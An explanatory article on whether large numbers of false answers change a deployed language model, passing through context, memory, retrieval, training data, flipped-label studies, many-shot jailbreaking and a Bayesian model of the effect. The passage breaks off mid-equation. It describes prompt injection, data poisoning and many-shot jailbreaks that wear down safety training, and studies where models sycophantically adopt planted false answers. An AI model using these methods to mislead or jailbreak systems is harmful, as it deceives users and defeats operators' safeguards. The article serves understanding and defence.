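# Changing a deployed language model by feeding it large numbers of false answers

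## How can a false answer affect a model that is already deployed?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The assistants ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The predictions depend on the model's weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers that training fixes before the model is released to the public. A model is deployed once people can use it. They then paste text into conversations, upload files, rate replies and publish web pages that the assistant may later search. Some of this material is false, sometimes deliberately. Whether a large number of false answers changes the model's later behavior depends mostly on where those answers end up.

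### Weights, context and what a chat leaves behind

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with one unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". An untrained model fills the gap more or less at random. The training software then adjusts the model's numerical weights slightly, so that its guesses move closer to the words people actually write, and repeats this over millions of sentences. OpenAI says that the finished model keeps only the adjusted weights and no copies of the sentences. This slightly oversimplifies what the model retains. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the extraction of training text from finished models in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, so the weights hold enough information to reproduce at least some passages.

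Engineers call this long first round pre-training. Shorter rounds follow, and every round changes the model's weights. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, often to fit it for a particular job. In preference tuning, people compare the model's replies, a second model learns to predict which replies they will prefer, and further training makes replies with high predicted scores more likely.

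A false answer given during ordinary use does not change a deployed model's parameters, which stay "frozen" while it generates text (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Telling an assistant that it did a good job, or that it got a capital city wrong, therefore has no effect on them. *Teaching AI to learn*, a Transformer article about models that might keep learning, considers this a good thing for now, because if every piece of feedback changed the parameters, bad actors could easily make a model racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

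Some research methods are exceptions, such as TTT-E2E, which updates a model's weights while it is running (S&P Global, 2026). Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes routine updates to commercial products as a harder step, because companies would first need good ways to handle poisoned data and forgetting, and to test an altered model and roll it back.

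A user can change the context, which is all the text the model has available when it answers. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the technical documentation for Claude, compares the context to a working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. Besides the user's messages, the context includes earlier replies, documents, images, the results of tools such as a web search, and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator (the company that runs the service). Training teaches the model to rank the system prompt above other text.

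Text in the context can change a model's answers considerably without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described it for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave the model a few worked examples, called demonstrations or "shots", such as English sentences with their French translations, and then an example whose answer it had to supply. They contrasted this with fine-tuning, which updates the weights and typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.

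Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or only recognises one from its training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards recognition, and describes in-context learning as an efficient way to activate knowledge from pre-training. If that is right, a list of wrong capitals would activate something the model has already learned, perhaps from texts in which every answer is wrong, rather than teach it any geography.

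An assistant seems to remember earlier messages because the software normally resends the whole conversation with each new one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface through which programmers reach Claude as stateless by default, so each request must include the full history. Programmers can write the assistant's earlier replies in that history themselves, so the context can contain a false answer that the assistant appears to have given.

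### Two hundred wrong capitals

Suppose a user pastes 200 questions about capital cities into a chat, each with a wrong answer, such as Lyon for France, Osaka for Japan, or Sydney for Australia. The user hopes the assistant will then say that the capital of Australia is Sydney, not Canberra as it would have said before.

The list is short enough for some current models to process at once. At roughly 15 tokens a pair (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes), it comes to about 3,000 tokens. GPT-3 had room for only 2,048, which is why Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations. Anthropic's larger models take a million, and the list would fill about 0.3 per cent of that.

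From the chat the pairs can reach four places, and nothing stops them from reaching several at once.

| Where the pairs end up | Whose answers they can affect | For how long | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current context | This user's, in this conversation | Until the text drops out of the context | A new conversation |
| A memory store | This user's, in later conversations | Until someone corrects or deletes the note | Deleting the note and every source it could come back from |
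| A document the model later retrieves | Anyone's, if their question brings the document up | As long as the search can still find it | Correcting, removing or blocking the document |
| A training set | Everyone's who uses a model trained on it | As long as that model is in service, possibly longer | Retraining without the pairs, or an approximate substitute |

The false pairs may drop out of the context before the chat ends. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can drop the oldest turns first when a conversation outgrows the available space, and that its software can also replace earlier parts with an automatic summary. That summary might keep the false capitals, omit them, or mention only that the user supplied a list. The user can also explicitly retract the list, but the context then contains both the correction and the 200 wrong pairs.

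A memory store (persistent memory) consists of notes that the assistant's software keeps outside the model and adds to the context of later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT does not retain every detail of every chat, so a short note that the user thinks Sydney is the capital is probably more likely to be kept than the full list. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes something similar. Claude saves topics during a chat and has them ready for the next one, and on paid plans it can also search old chats on request. The later conversation runs on the same weights. The only difference is that its context contains a false sentence that the user did not paste in that day and may well have forgotten.

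Removing the note takes more care than creating it. In both ChatGPT and Claude, a memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where the information first appeared, then check files and connected apps for other copies. Its "Don't mention this again" control makes ChatGPT bring the matter up less often but doesn't delete the source. Someone who only wants to see what effect the wrong capitals have can use a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude, neither of which adds to memory.

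The third destination is a public web page, or a folder that a company's assistant searches, where the user can put the list without needing a memory feature. NIST describes retrieval-augmented generation as a set-up in which a separate search system finds material relevant to a question and supplies it to the model in context. A colleague who asks about Australia could then get an answer that draws on the 200 pairs without having seen them. NIST adds that developers can modify a model's "internal knowledge" in this way without retraining. That wording is loose, because the added information is stored in the document collection, and once someone removes the list, later searches can't retrieve it. The list can also affect an answer only if the search finds it, and it competes with all the pages that give Canberra as the capital.

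A false answer can change the model's weights only by entering its training data, which is the slowest route. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT is trained further on people's conversations unless they opt out. The use of conversations for training is on by default for personal accounts and off by default for business accounts and API access. Opting out covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Public web pages are another source of training data, so the web-page version of the list could also be included.

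The pairs may still have no effect there, because OpenAI filters the material it gathers from the internet and 200 short lines are a minute share of what a model trains on. Any effect would appear in a later version of the model, perhaps under the same product name, and the version the user had been talking to would not change. Reversing the effect would be expensive. NIST distinguishes exact unlearning, in which a developer retrains the model without the unwanted data, either from scratch or from a saved earlier state, from approximate unlearning, which adjusts the parameters to remove the data's influence at lower cost but with weaker guarantees. A developer who reuses the same data for the next model would reproduce the problem in it.

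### What counts as a change

Say the assistant does answer Sydney. Many people would call that a changed model, and they could mean quite different things by it.

A model that has read 200 lines pairing countries with wrong cities may complete a new line beginning with Australia with Sydney only because that continues the pattern. Millière and Buckner suggest that in-context learning in general can be read as a form of pattern completion. A person who knows that the capital is Canberra might also write Sydney if they understood what sort of list it was.

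If the model stated a different belief, the change would show up in its answers to questions that aren't on the list. If a user asked in new words where Australia's parliament sits, the assistant would say Sydney, stand by it when challenged, and place the foreign embassies there too. "Belief" here means an answer that stays the same when the question is reworded and that affects other answers. We can check for that without settling whether a language model believes anything in the human sense.

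False answers may also change what the assistant does. Many assistants now work as agents, in which software passes the model's output to tools, puts the results back into the context and runs the model again until the task is finished. NIST warns that hostile text in this loop could hijack an agent and make it do what an attacker specified. In the example, an agent with a travel-booking tool might buy a ticket to Sydney for a meeting at the Australian parliament. If it filled in the booking form from the list, it might do this even while correctly telling the user that the capital is Canberra. Starting a new conversation would remove the 200 pairs from the context, but the ticket would still be booked.

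### Injection, poisoning and two motives

Security researchers call one hostile use of these routes prompt injection. NIST's glossary defines it as an attack that exploits the way applications join untrusted text to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the operator. The attack works because the model receives instructions and data together as one run of text. In ordinary usage, the term covers any text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction or, more loosely, as a pattern to follow. The injection is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives through a web page, file or other resource that the attacker controls.

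In a data poisoning attack, the attacker controls part of the training data, either by inserting examples or by altering existing ones.

The web page with the wrong capitals would be an indirect prompt injection, at least in the looser sense, if an assistant fetched it during a chat, and data poisoning if a developer collected it for the next round of training. Memory notes do not fit either term neatly, because they persist like training data but act on the model as part of its prompt. Where to draw the line is disputed.

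Both terms assume an attacker, but some people who feed a model false answers aren't attacking it. Some want to manipulate the model so that it misleads others or evades the operator's rules. Others think it is wrong or slanted on some subject and try to correct it with examples, sometimes deliberately exaggerated to offset the slant. An answer can also contradict what the model learned in training and still be true. If a country moves its capital after training ends, for example, the new capital is the correct answer. Because a manipulation and a correction can be identical word for word, telling them apart requires other information from the context or the text's provenance, the record of who wrote it and where it came from.

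## Does a model repeat false answers that it finds in its context?

The first broad test of this suggested that wrong answers in a prompt hardly matter. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested language models on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 16 example questions and their answers in each prompt. They then replaced the examples' correct answers (such as "positive" for a cheerful review) with ones picked at random from the possible answers. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all the models.

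Other changes to the demonstrations often did more damage. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated collection lowered several models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points in the models that predicted the label directly from the text. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly indicate the kind of input text, the possible labels and the format of an answer. The model would then have to get the answer itself from its training, which agrees with the view that models use demonstrations to recognise a task rather than to learn it.

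But random labels are a weak test of whether a model will repeat falsehoods. When there are two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct by chance, and they follow no consistent false rule that a model could learn. Min and colleagues also tested demonstrations with only wrong labels, and these still gave most of the benefit of having demonstrations. The exception was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, whose classification performance dropped by nearly 10 per cent.

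### Scores below chance

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, gave models a false rule that they could follow. Their flipped-label prompts contained 16 demonstrations for each label, with every positive review labelled "negative" and every negative review labelled "positive". The researchers graded the models' answers on new items against the true labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3 per cent after correct demonstrations and 22.5 per cent after flipped ones. Small models' scores changed little and often stayed at or above 50 per cent.

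Text-davinci-002 scored 22.5 per cent, well below the 50 per cent or so it would have scored by guessing if the flipped labels had only confused it. To be wrong 77.5 per cent of the time, a model has to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones quite well and then give the opposite label. Reversing all of its usual answers would have lowered text-davinci-002's score to 9.7 per cent, so it behaved roughly as if it reversed five answers in six.

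It must therefore have used the pairing of texts and labels, which Min and colleagues had found to matter little. The two results are compatible. When a task has only two possible labels, making every label wrong is the same as flipping them, but most of the models that Min and colleagues tested were small. The original GPT-3 was large, at an estimated 175 billion parameters, yet its accuracy fell only to the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues counted it as a "small" model because it behaved like one, which makes their claim about size slightly circular. The evidence from Google's PaLM is cleaner because its three versions differ only in size. With flipped labels, PaLM scored as low as 31 per cent.

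Deployed assistants have also been through instruction tuning, a kind of fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions. This tuning made PaLM models harder to flip, and the tuned versions never scored clearly below chance. They got better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", so the tuning hadn't made them worse at learning from demonstrations. Wei and colleagues infer that it strengthened the prior even more than it strengthened this ability. Instruction tuning doesn't always prevent flipping, since text-davinci-002 flipped and came from a family that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions.

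### How the wrong answer takes over

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for the cause in eleven models, including GPT-J, the exception in the 2022 study. They compared prompts with only correct labels and prompts with "permuted" labels, in which each category always receives the same wrong label. GPT-J was less accurate with permuted labels, and the gap tended to widen with more demonstrations, reaching 28 points at 40, the most they tried. Random labels lowered its accuracy by 15 points.

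On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the wrong label that the demonstrations had assigned to the input's category, about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as at the start. If the demonstrations had merely confused the model, its errors would have been spread over all the wrong labels.

These models process text in a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to a running internal state. Normally the software turns that state into word probabilities only after the last layer. Halawi and colleagues made the same conversion after every layer, a method called the logit lens, to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. Suppose that a prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", other things just as wrongly, and ends with beet. On their account, this happens:

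1. In the early layers, the prediction that the logit lens reads off is about as accurate as it would be after true demonstrations.
2. At a "critical layer", which is in nearly the same place for almost every task (around layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J), accuracy after true and after false demonstrations separates sharply. The researchers suspect that the model's internal state only encodes by this depth whether a demonstration is correct.
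3. In later layers, some attention heads look back from beet to the labels that followed other vegetables. An attention head is a component that carries information from one position in the text to another.
4. These heads raise the probability of the label they find there, "sport", and later layers pass the change on to the output.

Halawi and colleagues call these heads false induction heads, after the induction heads that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same word. They scored each head by how much it attended to labels after items of the same category as the one being classified, minus the average for the other categories. Using only the toy task with vegetables, sports and animals, they chose the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1 per cent of the total. Switching off these five closed an average of 38.9 per cent of the accuracy gap between true and false demonstrations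 across 14 other datasets, and reduced accuracy only slightly after true demonstrations. Switching off five random heads barely reduced the gap.

The heads are therefore one cause but not the only one, since most of the gap remained. This explanation fits GPT-J better than some other models. Removing everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy after false demonstrations from 37.4 to 47.7 per cent. Doing the same to the larger GPT-NeoX raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point, and switching off only its late heads lowered it slightly.

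Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model "knows" the right answer and says the wrong one. The layer-by-layer results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the model's prior affects its predictions at earlier layers than the information from the demonstrations does. An early correct prediction would then be an unfinished calculation rather than an answer that the model settled on and then suppressed.

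*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) later reported a similar sequence in a different setting. Liu gave six base models (models not tuned as assistants) eight demonstrations with the same label, such as "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12 per cent or less, compared with 51 to 86 per cent after a balanced mixture of labels. In a small Llama model, the logit lens gave "dog" almost every time at layers 9 to 11, but never by layer 14.

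In a second experiment, the labels were assorted nonsense words, and the correct word received less than 0.2 per cent of the probability. Liu describes this as retrieval from the labels in the context. This is hard to call an error, because a person asked to continue such a list would probably write a nonsense word too. Liu also found that the attention heads responsible promote labels in general, and that switching them off also reduced accuracy after balanced demonstrations.

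Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced the copying in more detail in three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. In the middle layers, attention heads write the category of each example sentence into the internal state at its label, so that state holds both the label and the category. In later layers, about ninety heads in Qwen3-4B compare the new sentence with the stored categories and copy the labels whose categories match.

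This process does not depend on whether the labels are true. It also involves many heads, none of which contributes much to the answer. If GPT-J works in a similar way, that would explain why removing five heads left most of the gap in place. "False induction head" is probably a misleading name for a component that would copy a correct label just as readily.

### False sums and false facts

Swapping category labels is quite different from pasting wrong capitals into a chat. Two small experiments that one person posted to an online forum were more similar to the latter. The first gave GPT-4 up to 1,024 false single-digit sums, followed by an unfinished one, with 100 trials at each length. GPT-4 gave wrong answers more often as the number of false sums rose to 32, then less often, then more often again, but never in more than 38 of 100 trials. The experimenter could not explain the dip. After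 one to four false sums, GPT-4 sometimes began to remark that the sequence was wrong, and the experimenter set these replies aside as misformatted.

The second experiment asked GPT-3.5 simple factual questions with two options, such as whether apples are red or blue. The conversation contained up to ten earlier questions, each with a false answer presented as the assistant's. The published version of the paper corrects a programming bug that had dramatically changed the data in an earlier version. In the corrected data, one or two false answers had little effect under most system prompts, but after ten, GPT-3.5 answered falsely about 70 per cent of the time. When the system prompt told it to be consistent with its earlier answers, the rate rose above 90 per cent after only four false answers. Calling the model superintelligent in the system prompt made no detectable difference.

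The models and prompts differ, so the gap between 38 and 70 per cent could have several causes. One likely cause is that each wrong total was the sum of two random digits, so earlier lines didn't help the model predict the next wrong number. When there are only two options, by contrast, the rule "choose the false one" gives a definite answer. The 200 wrong capitals fall somewhere between these cases. The model can copy Sydney if the list includes Australia. Otherwise, it can infer at most, from examples such as Lyon for France and Osaka for Japan, that the answer is a big city other than the capital.

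Both experiments are informal and tested models from several years ago, but they suggest that large numbers of falsehoods affect a model more when the falsehoods indicate which false answer to give.

### Can small models do it?

By 2023, it seemed that only very large models could follow flipped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Krishna Kumar set out to confirm this for the small open models that many people now run themselves. Kumar tested eight of them, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on eight tasks, using up to eight flipped demonstrations.

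The headline finding, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, follows from the definition. An answer counts as an override only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible when the two differ. The accuracy figures do provide evidence. On a standard sentiment test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tuned as an assistant fell from 92.5 per cent after correct demonstrations to 47.4 per cent, close to guessing, after flipped ones. On news topics, where there are four possible labels, it chose the label that the false rule called for only 20.8 per cent of the time. Eight examples disrupted the model's prior but did not replace it with a new rule. They may have been too few, since Wei and colleagues used 32 in a two-way task.

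Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, reached a more positive conclusion with even smaller models, which had about a billion parameters. Some were transformers, the usual design, which relies on attention. Others were state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text, or hybrids of the two. With up to 32 demonstrations, all the models got better at giving the flipped answer, and those with attention improved most.

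Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that every design can learn an unfamiliar association from its context. But they measured improvement relative to each model's score without demonstrations. A model that answers from its training starts well below chance when the flipped answer counts as correct, so it can gain many points just by becoming unsure. The result makes it unlikely that only attention heads can pick up false patterns, but it is less clear whether these models reversed their answers.

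Gao and Gao provide a better measure. They tested four Qwen3 base models with twelve demonstrations, writing each prompt once with normal labels and once with the two labels swapped. For each version they calculated a margin, which is the log-probability of the label that fits the demonstrations minus that of the other label. The demonstrations and the meaning of the words favor the same label when the labels are normal and different labels when they are swapped. Half the sum of the two margins therefore measures the effect of the demonstrations, and half the difference measures the effect of word meaning.

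| Model size (parameters) | Margin, normal labels | Margin, flipped labels | Pull of demonstrations | Pull of word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The smallest model is almost evenly split between the two labels. The largest favors the flipped label by a factor of nearly three, a small preference compared with the one it shows for normal labels. The largest model also has the strongest prior of the four, but larger models follow flipped labels more because the influence of the demonstrations grows faster than the prior does. Gao and Gao found that attention heads that suppress the influence of word meaning have a larger combined effect in the larger models.

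These results show a gradual shift rather than a threshold. The finding about instruction tuning may not generalise either, because tuning the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 as an assistant multiplied both pulls by about 2.5 and left their ratio unchanged. Demonstrations alone still work poorly on some tasks. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), they did very badly on a flipped yes-or-no question about whether a series of steps leads back to its starting point, while fine-tuning did much better.

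### Playing along or being misled

Wei and colleagues treat following flipped labels as an ability that large models have and small ones lack, while Halawi and colleagues treat much the same behavior as harmful imitation. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the prompts don't make clear what the user wants. If someone gives 32 reviews flipped labels and asks for a label for one more, they may want that label flipped too.

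False answers are easy to interpret when the user has announced a game. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) uses a hand-written conversation in which the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for opposite answers. The model's scripted reply is also in reverse, and denies that it is opposite day. A false answer after that exchange is not a sign that the model has the facts wrong. The study's main finding, stated in its title, also makes it risky to use the model's internal representations to check whether it has the facts wrong. If those representations shift during a conversation, a measurement that normally indicates what the model treats as true might not mean the same thing during a game.

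Further questions, such as the earlier one about where Australia's parliament sits, are a better test of whether the model has been misled. If the user says they need the answer for a real trip, a model that was only continuing the list should say Canberra, and one that still says Sydney has been misled. Most flipped-label studies asked only for the next item in the same format. They show that models follow false patterns, but not whether a model would repeat the falsehood in answer to a sincere question, or whether the falsehood would spread to other subjects.

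In some recent experiments, the user does evidently want the problem solved, and nobody has announced a game. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro spatial reasoning problems in conversations that already contained a wrong answer to the same problem. Either the user had suggested this answer ("I think the correct answer is ...") or it was presented as the assistant's own earlier reply. Accuracy fell by an average of 39 per cent when the wrong answer came from the user and 37 per cent when it was attributed to the assistant.

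The extra text might have caused some of this regardless of what it said. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* that even correct demonstrations can lower accuracy, especially with small models and hard tasks. But Nam and colleagues also checked which mistakes the models made. They gave seven small open models difficult science questions with four options, and planted one wrong option, chosen at random, as the assistant's earlier answer. After ten repetitions, between 75 and 99 per cent of the models' wrong choices were the planted one. If the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, about a third would have matched it. A model's accuracy on a question without the planted answer was only weakly related to its accuracy with it.

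Agreeableness towards the user and consistency with earlier text both seem to lead models to repeat false answers. On coding problems, wrong suggestions from the user did more harm than earlier mistakes attributed to the assistant. On controversial claims, however, the three commercial models abandoned their usual position in 28 per cent of replies when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18 per cent when it came from the user.

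Newer models still repeat false answers from their context. *When Context Misleads* (2026) sorts answers by whether they agree with reality, with a misleading context or with neither. GPT-5.6 Sol did best among the selected frontier models, but it gave the real answer only 49.57 per cent of the time and the context's answer 40.43 per cent. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 all gave the context's answer more often than the real one. The test is designed to mislead models, so these percentages don't estimate how often models are misled in ordinary use. Among the Qwen3 base models, larger ones were better at in-context learning and worse at resisting misleading context, and most of the effect came from demonstrations. This matches the flipped-label result, except that here following the context counts as a weakness.

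There is little evidence on whether reasoning before answering helps a model notice false answers in its context. In experiments by Nam and colleagues, wrong answers in the conversation lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy even though it could spend up to 2,048 tokens on reasoning. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) compared versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that also reads images, with and without reasoning. Both learned equally well from examples, including pictures that contradicted what the model would expect from its training. The examples in that study were correct and the model's expectations were wrong, so it was right to follow the context. Neither study tested whether much longer reasoning would help a model reject a list of false answers.

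Training can make a model less likely to repeat false answers from its context without making it ignore the context altogether. Nam and colleagues trained three small models on problems with planted wrong answers, and rewarded them for solving the problems anyway. When the context was misleading, these models' accuracy was 43 to 60 per cent higher than that of models trained the same way without planted errors. The improvement carried over to subjects outside the training set, but the training didn't reliably make the models better at correcting their own mistakes.

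## How does the effect grow with the number of false answers?

Most experiments with flipped labels used a few dozen examples at most, often because the prompt had no room for more. That limit has largely gone. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that models could take in about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay, and that by April 2024 some could take in a million or more, the length of several long novels. Researchers could then test whether a model that keeps its prior after sixteen false examples also keeps it after two thousand.

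### From dozens of examples to thousands

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 8,192 examples in one prompt. To test false labels, they used negative, neutral and positive sentences about finance. They rotated the labels, labelling negative sentences "neutral", neutral ones "positive" and positive ones "negative", and counted how often Gemini gave the rotated label for a new sentence.

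With few examples, Gemini gave flipped labels after flipped examples much less reliably than it gave normal labels after normal examples. The gap nearly closed as the number of examples rose towards 2,048. More examples may therefore change a prior that looks fixed after 32, though Gemini is a different model from the ones that resisted flipping in earlier studies.

Under the rotated labels, Gemini's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the label it chose, first fell, then rose steeply and levelled off. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a few examples may trigger the wrong skill from training, and that this effect fades as examples accumulate. A simpler possible explanation is that a model moving from one answer to another has to pass through a stretch where neither has a high probability.

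More examples did not always help, even when they were correct. On competition mathematics, Gemini did best with about 125 worked solutions and got worse with more. On graduate-level science questions, it did worse with 250 examples than with 125. Its summaries of news articles got worse beyond 50 examples, and some of them contained invented dates. The researchers could not fully explain any of these declines. But on a long puzzle about odd and even counts, accuracy was still improving at 8,192 examples. The researchers take this as a sign that the model can do something like training within the context.

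### The power law

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured how the effect of bad examples grows with their number. A jailbreak gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. The researchers filled prompts with invented dialogues in which an assistant behaved badly, then checked whether the real model did the same. Five dialogues had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, around 128 were enough for every model they tried: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

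Counting bad replies is a crude measure while they are still rare, so the researchers also recorded the probability that the model gave to a particular bad reply. They worked with its negative logarithm, −log P. This is 0 for a certainty, about 0.69 for a probability of 50 per cent, and about 6.9 for one in a thousand. On average it followed a power law:

−log P = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, C sets how high the curve starts, and α sets how quickly it falls as examples accumulate. The curve never falls below K, however many examples there are. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and α is its steepness. For example, with the invented values C = 6.9, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the probability is 0.1 per cent after one example and 50 per cent after a hundred.

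The law matters here because it also holds for harmless tasks. Anil and colleagues found the same form on trivia and common-sense questions, among others, and concluded that these jailbreaks probably work through ordinary in-context learning. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a larger α on many tasks, so they needed fewer examples.

False facts may not fit this pattern so neatly. Anil and colleagues mention earlier work by Freeman and others (2023) in which long lists of incorrect facts behaved differently, and GPT-4's errors after false sums rose, dipped and rose again. −log P also needs to be read with caution. On Agarwal and colleagues' mathematics and science questions, it kept improving for the correct solution while Gemini got a smaller share of the questions right. Such problems have many acceptable solutions, and the probability of one is little guide to the probability of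 the rest. For a one-word answer like the name of a capital, −log P is probably a better guide to what the model will write.

The effect spread further when the examples were more varied. The attack failed when Anil and colleagues drew all the examples from one topic and asked about another, but it worked as well as before when they drew them from many topics, still leaving out the one they asked about. By analogy, a list of 200 wrong capitals would probably have little effect on a model's answers about chemistry, but a list of errors on many topics might change them.

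### Does safety training remove the effect or delay it?

We can tell from C and α. If training lowers α to about zero, extra examples stop mattering. If it only raises C, the same thing happens after more examples. Anil and colleagues measured both during the usual safety training, first on written examples of good replies and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies and penalises bad ones. C rose and α did not fall.

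They then trained models specifically to behave well after prompts containing up to ten bad dialogues, and tested them with up to thirty. Again C rose and α hardly changed. In its summary, Anthropic wrote that this kind of training "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

The delay can still be long. With K at zero, the number of examples needed to reach a given probability is proportional to C^(1/α), so with α = 0.5, doubling C quadruples the number. If that many examples don't fit into the context, the attack can't reach that probability, and Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for models with a limited context. They doubt that it is a lasting solution, because other attack methods can lower C again.

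### Examples as evidence

The power law describes the curve's shape but doesn't explain it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar curve from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. The paper assumes that the model is in effect choosing between two accounts of the text it is given. For the capitals, one account would be that the answers in this conversation follow a false rule, and the other that they are normal.

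1. Bayes' theorem states that the odds on the false rule after reading the examples equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio, namely how probable the examples are under the false rule divided by how probable they are under the normal one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the new log odds are the old log odds plus the evidence.
2. Each example that breaks a rule lowers the log-probability of the examples under that rule by a fixed amount. If all N examples follow the false rule, they never break it, and they break the normal rule N times. The evidence for the false rule therefore grows in proportion to N.
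3. Real models respond more slowly than that. Bigelow and colleagues therefore bring in the power law and let the contribution of the nth example shrink in proportion to n^(−α). Adding up the contributions from the first example to the Nth gives a total roughly proportional to N^(1−α).
4. The result is log odds = b + γN^(1−α).
5. The sigmoid function turns log odds into a probability: P = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)).

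The symbols have fairly concrete meanings:

- b is the logarithm of the prior odds. It is strongly negative if the model would hardly ever give the false answer unprompted.
- γ (gamma) is the strength of the evidence. Since 1 raised to any power is 1, it is also the amount that the first example adds to the log odds.
- α (alpha) is the rate at which later examples lose weight. At α = 0 every example counts in full. At α = 0.5 the total grows with the square root of N, so it takes four times as many examples to get twice the evidence.

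Bigelow and colleagues base the third step on observation rather than on Bayes' theorem. An ideal reasoner who treated the examples as independent would have α = 0, and nothing in the theorem explains why language models discount later examples. The theorem does explain why the model separates a starting point, b, from the evidence that accumulates on top of it.

It also explains the long flat start. Adding 1 to the log odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This can raise the probability of a false answer from 0.1 to about 0.27 per cent, which nobody would notice in a chat. Near even odds, the same addition raises it from 38 to 62 per cent, and close to certainty it again makes hardly any difference. The behavior can therefore seem to change all at once even when the evidence builds up quite smoothly.

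### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real model. Suppose that γ and α are both 0.5 and the prior odds on the false rule are 1 to 1,000, so b is about −6.908. After 50 false answers, the evidence is 0.5 × √50, or about 3.5, so the log odds are about −3.4 and the probability of the false rule is about 3 per cent. The probability reaches 50 per cent when the evidence cancels b, at N = (6.908 / 0.5)², or about 191 false answers.

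| False answers in the context | Probability, prior odds 1 to 1,000 | Probability, prior odds 1 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 191 | 50% | 9% |
| 339 | 91% | 50% |
| 400 | 96% | 69% |
| 800 | 99.9% | 99.3% |

Making the false rule ten times less likely at the outset moves the halfway point from about 191 false answers to about 339. The number less than doubles because the prior enters the sum as a logarithm. A list of 200 wrong capitals would raise the probability of a false answer to slightly over 50 per cent in the first case and about 10 per cent in the second. Two models with error rates of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent, which look equally reliable in ordinary use, could therefore react very differently to the same list.

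The turn is also more gradual than the word "sudden" implies. In the first column, the effect rises from 10 per cent at about 89 false answers to 90 per cent at about 332, and even at the steepest point each extra answer adds only about half a percentage point. Published curves look sharper partly because researchers usually plot the number of examples on a logarithmic axis.

### Steering, and how well the equation fits

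To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues used activation steering to change b without changing the examples. They recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, after answers of the target kind and after answers of the opposite kind. They averaged the states for each kind and took the difference between the two averages, which is called a steering vector. They then added a multiple m of this vector to the internal state at one layer while the model was answering.

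If steering changes only the prior, it should add a fixed amount to the log odds, whatever the number of examples:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

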